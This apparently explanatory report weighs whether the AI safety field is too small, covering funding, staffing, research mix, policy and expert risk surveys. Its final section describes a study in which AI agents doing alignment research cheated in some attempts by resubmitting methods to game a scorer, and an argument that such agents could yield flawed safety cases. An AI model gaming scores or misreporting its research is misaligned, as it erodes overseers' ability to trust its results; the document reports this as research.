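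Gilson reports Jones's view that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips that could pay for safety research. The tax might also slow development, but its value would depend on how much the research and the slowdown reduced the risk.

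## Judging whether the field is too small

A field is too small if one more person or dollar would do more good there than in the best alternative use. That depends on what the newcomer would work on, who would supervise them and whether anyone would use the results. A headcount doesn't show any of this, so a field of 1,100 people might have useful work for ten thousand more or struggle to find enough for another fifty.

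The answer can also differ between people and money. An extra $1 million may achieve little at an organization that can't hire fast enough, while one good research manager might let it take on five new researchers.

### The case for a much larger field

People who think the field is far too small usually begin by arguing that even a small chance of human extinction could justify a large effort to prevent it. Current spending on that effort is a small fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argued that spending on alignment was so low that easy discoveries should remain, so even a modest increase could have a substantial effect.

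Many machine-learning researchers also want more safety work. The best-known figure comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), which found that 68% of respondents thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it had at the time. The survey dates from autumn 2019, when the field was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

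The question described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who wanted fewer errors in medical software could therefore support giving safety a higher priority without worrying about extinction. A 2016 survey had found that only 47% wanted a higher priority, but it used a narrower definition that excluded work aimed mainly at improving capabilities. Zhang and colleagues warn that the change of definition may explain the increase.

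The 2016 survey was the first of four by the research group AI Impacts. In the 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to DailyAI. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the group published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, as 10%. The 2023 figure was 5%.

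That fourth round had a response rate of only 10%, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some evidence against this from the 2023 round. The invitations didn't mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This supports the risk estimates but doesn't directly test the answers to the question about priorities. Portfolio adds that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less in the conferences and journals the survey sampled.

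These answers don't show how much bigger the field should be. A researcher who wants safety to have a higher priority might want a 10% increase or a tenfold one. Someone who wanted more in 2019 might be satisfied with the field in 2026.

### The one-third proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed that AI companies give at least a third of their research budgets to safety and ethics. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D in 2025. A third of that would have been $6.4 billion, more than three times what Manifund expects philanthropic funders to give in 2026. At Anthropic, safety used about 6% of research computing during the one week for which the company has given a figure. A third would be more than five times that.

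The companies would struggle to staff such an increase. In the earlier illustration, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI spent $46.6 billion on R&D in 2025, a third of which is $15.5 billion. If a quarter of that $15.5 billion paid for staff who cost $400,000 to $1.5 million each, the four companies would need roughly 2,600 to 9,700 safety workers, compared with the 373 that Glass.ai found.

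Companies could fill some of these jobs by moving engineers from other work, as Anthropic did temporarily with about 150 product engineers in 2026. If the engineers came from capabilities teams, the rule would also slow capabilities research, which might reduce the risk as much as the extra safety research would.

A company could also meet the target without changing much. "Safety and ethics" might include product filters, bias tests and user monitoring, which companies already pay for. Commitments like this can easily widen, as OpenAI's 20% pledge did when Sam Altman later extended it to safety work across the whole company. Checking compliance with a one-third rule would require a definition of "safety and ethics" and an auditor.

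### Whether the field can use more money

Some people accept the argument from the stakes but think the field is now limited less by money than by a shortage of experienced mentors, managers and research plans worth funding. Their concern is the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much more money or staff it can take on before the extra is poorly used.

Funding has grown faster than the workforce. Giving by four large funders rose 83% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of technical safety workers has probably grown by 20% to 30% a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit at least $1 billion in 2026. Spent over three years at an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that money would employ about 1,100 people, as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Growth of 25% would add only about 150 people in a year to his 604 technical FTEs. However, some of the money will go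 to computing, which can be bought faster than researchers can be trained.

The field isn't short of applicants. MATS offered places to only about one in 18 people who applied for summer 2026. Some of those it turned away could probably have done useful work, but nobody knows how many.

MATS's own figures give little support to the idea that mentors are the main shortage. MATS had about three participants for each mentor in winter 2023–24, but just over one in summer 2026. Applications to become a mentor have also grown faster than applications to become a fellow. But the newer mentors may have less experience, and advising a fellow for 12 weeks is much easier than managing an employee for several years.

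The field may have too few organizations where trained people can work. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues this because applications are growing much faster than the number of people in research jobs. But about 80% of former fellows seem to stay in the field, so most people who get a fellowship probably find work afterwards. These figures are consistent if the field can employ nearly everyone it trains but trains only a small fraction of those who want to join.

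Evidence from grants is mixed too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round was more than twice as large as expected. The fund may have found more good projects, or it may have had more to spend because Dustin Moskovitz contributed. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to double its research staff to more than 30 within a year. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organization, will be a harder test of whether the field can absorb more money, because Resolution has to build a management team while it hires.

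Even a company team can be short of both people and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had too few people to use all the computing power the company had promised, and it reportedly couldn't get the smaller amounts it asked for.

Extra money can still help when the field is short of managers, because donors can pay to train them, recruit experienced people from companies or help a good researcher start an organization. These investments take time to produce research, so the field could use much more money over five years than in the next twelve months.

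Funders could test absorptive capacity directly by publishing the size and expected value of the best projects they turned down for lack of money, and how much money they left unspent because they found nothing good enough to fund. Employers could report how long senior jobs stay open and how many suitable candidates they reject because nobody has time to supervise them.

### The mix of work

Other critics think the field has enough people, but that they work on the wrong things. Few of the conference papers counted earlier deal directly with control, deception or biological risk, while interpretability is the largest topic. Many of the rest concern jailbreaks or training on human feedback, which companies have commercial reasons to fund. The conference tracker's developers think efforts to improve the field should focus on the quality and relevance of research, not only on adding papers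 and researchers.

*Expert Survey* supports part of this criticism. Its researchers asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. The areas they rated most promising included tests for specific dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks and deception, and better oversight of AI agents. Few conference papers cover dangerous-capability tests, although companies and government institutes do much of this testing without publishing it at conferences.

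A wider panel might choose different priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. No more than 27% of the experts named any one risk among their top three concerns. They estimated that even with cost-effective measures, five risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These included three that most technical safety research hardly addresses: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

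The panel set a low threshold for catastrophe, which $100 billion in losses could meet, so its results are weak evidence about extinction risk. They do suggest that doubling the number of interpretability researchers would not change many of the risks that worry experts.

Defenders of the present mix can reply that basic research often helps with problems the researchers didn't have in mind. For example, a method for reading a model's internal calculations might one day detect deception, even if its inventors never mentioned that use. Researchers also aren't interchangeable, since someone who is excellent at interpretability may be a mediocre biosecurity analyst.

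A poor mix of research can also be a reason to enlarge the field. If only a few dozen people work on controlling AI systems that resist oversight, the quickest remedy may be to recruit more people without moving anyone from interpretability. A donor who agrees with the critics can still support growth if the new money goes to the neglected branches.

### Company staff, policy and a slowdown

Some people in the field doubt that hiring more safety staff at AI companies achieves much. Those staff may find a serious problem, but executives decide whether to delay a product because of it. Safety staff can also make a company look responsible while it keeps racing its competitors.

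Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, describes how their views differ. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented, so the interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how common each view is.

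Unlike outsiders, company staff can study a model before release, change how it is trained and examine records that the company would never publish. This access matters most when executives are willing to act on what staff find, and that willingness varies between companies and over time.

One argument for a slowdown is that if governments or companies delayed a dangerous system by one year, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would have another year to prepare for it. Doing the same extra work without the delay would require doubling the technical workforce for a year. A small policy group that helped bring about even a short delay could therefore do more than hundreds of extra researchers. But the group could also achieve nothing, and a slowdown that only the most careful companies joined might put less careful ones in the lead.

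Political support for such measures has changed quickly. In March 2025, Fox argued that the public paid too little attention to AI for costly regulation to succeed, so governments should first fund alignment research, which was cheap and uncontroversial. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that by September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for an immediate pause and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon for slower development. This weakens Fox's reason for putting regulation second, but his reasons for funding research still apply.

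Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews survey wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. The sample is too small to show precisely what the wider research community thinks.

### Whether the risk is overstated

The field could also be large enough if the danger is smaller than its members believe. According to Texas Public Radio, supporters of faster development think fears of extinction are overblown, while another group sees AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both utopian and catastrophic predictions.

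The latest AI Impacts survey gives skeptics some support, because researchers' answers varied widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A commenter on his article replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the chance as far as possible.

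Whether they do depends on the cost. In the corrected version of Jones's central case, safety spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. That threshold is higher than the survey's lower quartile but well below its median. The survey question also included a permanent loss of human power and set no deadline, so the answers don't fit the model exactly.

A low estimate of the risk doesn't by itself make present spending excessive. The highest illustrative total for 2026 was $10.3 billion worldwide. At $7.5 million for each of 340 million American lives, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.0004 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at only 0.1% could still support the spending if they thought it would remove about 1/250 of that risk. Thinking the research won't work at all is a stronger reason to oppose the spending than thinking the risk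 is low.

AI ethics researchers also object that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts people from bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Silva's finding that safety papers have overtaken ethics papers fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because ethics research can grow while safety research grows faster. Better evidence would show that grants, researchers or legislators' time had moved from ethics to safety. A donor could avoid the conflict by funding work that serves both fields, such as independent audits of AI systems.

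### Comparisons with other fields

A commenter on McAleese's 2025 count thought the AI safety field was puny compared with work on climate change. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that the UK had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, about 630 times McAleese's worldwide figure of 1,100 for AI safety.

The UK figure uses an industry approach, which counts everyone who works in a green industry, whatever their job. Many of these people install, run or maintain technology that already works. A comparable count for AI would include everyone who filters, monitors or secures AI products. People who research new ways to limit climate change would be a fairer comparison for the safety field.

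Similar problems affect comparisons with other kinds of safety work.

| Field | What makes the comparison fair | What makes it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Accidents are rare but can do enormous harm, and design errors are hard to correct later | Reactors change slowly, and engineers understand the main ways they fail |
| Aviation | Competing companies all benefit from learning why one aircraft crashed | Most safety staff apply established methods to a huge number of flights |
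| Medicines | The developer has to pay for tests before it can sell the product | Trials also test whether a drug works, so their cost is dual-purpose |
| Climate change | The harm is global, and companies have too little reason to prevent it | Most green jobs apply known solutions and don't involve research |

These fields are more useful for deciding what rules AI safety needs than how many people it needs. For example, the number of people who test drugs depends on how many drugs companies develop and what regulators require. If governments required similar evidence before the release of an AI model, companies would have to hire many more safety testers, regardless of how many researchers the field needs. Today's workforce may therefore be small partly because governments don't require this evidence.

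McAleese responded to the comparison with climate jobs by saying that it was hard to choose a comparable field for AI safety, because the number of people working on similar projects varies so widely. The Apollo program employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. He preferred to compare AI safety with recent technical projects that had a specific goal, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major problem. His figures for those projects came from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking. His comparison may also be too optimistic if he thought mainly of successful projects.

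Another reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough but thought having too few was much worse than having too many. An oversized field wastes some money and careers, while an undersized one might fail to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to err on the side of growth, provided the extra people don't take up so much of experienced researchers' time that the best work slows down.

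### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts are becoming a less reliable measure of effort because AI systems can do some safety research. An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested this on ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

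Five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents then shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

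The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. The mean fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a method had to work on all of them. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the methods didn't eliminate the failures. In further tests on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

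For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, and add that researchers at frontier companies might have produced stronger ideas.

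Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The $960 excludes the chips used for training and the work of the people who designed the experiment and chose the benchmarks.

The agents also needed supervision. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to cheat might be more difficult to catch.

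The most important limitation is that every failure in the study already had benchmarks. By contrast, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without trying to sabotage the work, AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system because they believed it was safe.

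Automation could therefore ease the shortage of people for well-measured problems while making it worse for other problems. Donors could buy computing power to run more attempts at reducing sycophancy, but experienced researchers, who are already hard to recruit, would still have to discover new kinds of failure, design tests for them and judge whether the results are convincing.

Automated research may not help safety catch up with capabilities either. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could improve more slowly, because capabilities researchers get clearer and quicker feedback on whether their methods work. Some serious safety failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so experiments on them would take much longer than the study's 30-minute training runs.

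An estimator should list three separate figures: the human FTEs, the computing power used for automated safety research, and the hours people spend checking its results. Converting the agents' hours into FTEs would give a meaningless number. Five agents working for 48 hours each add up to 240 hours, about an eighth of a person's working year, but a person could not have built and tested 150 methods in that time.
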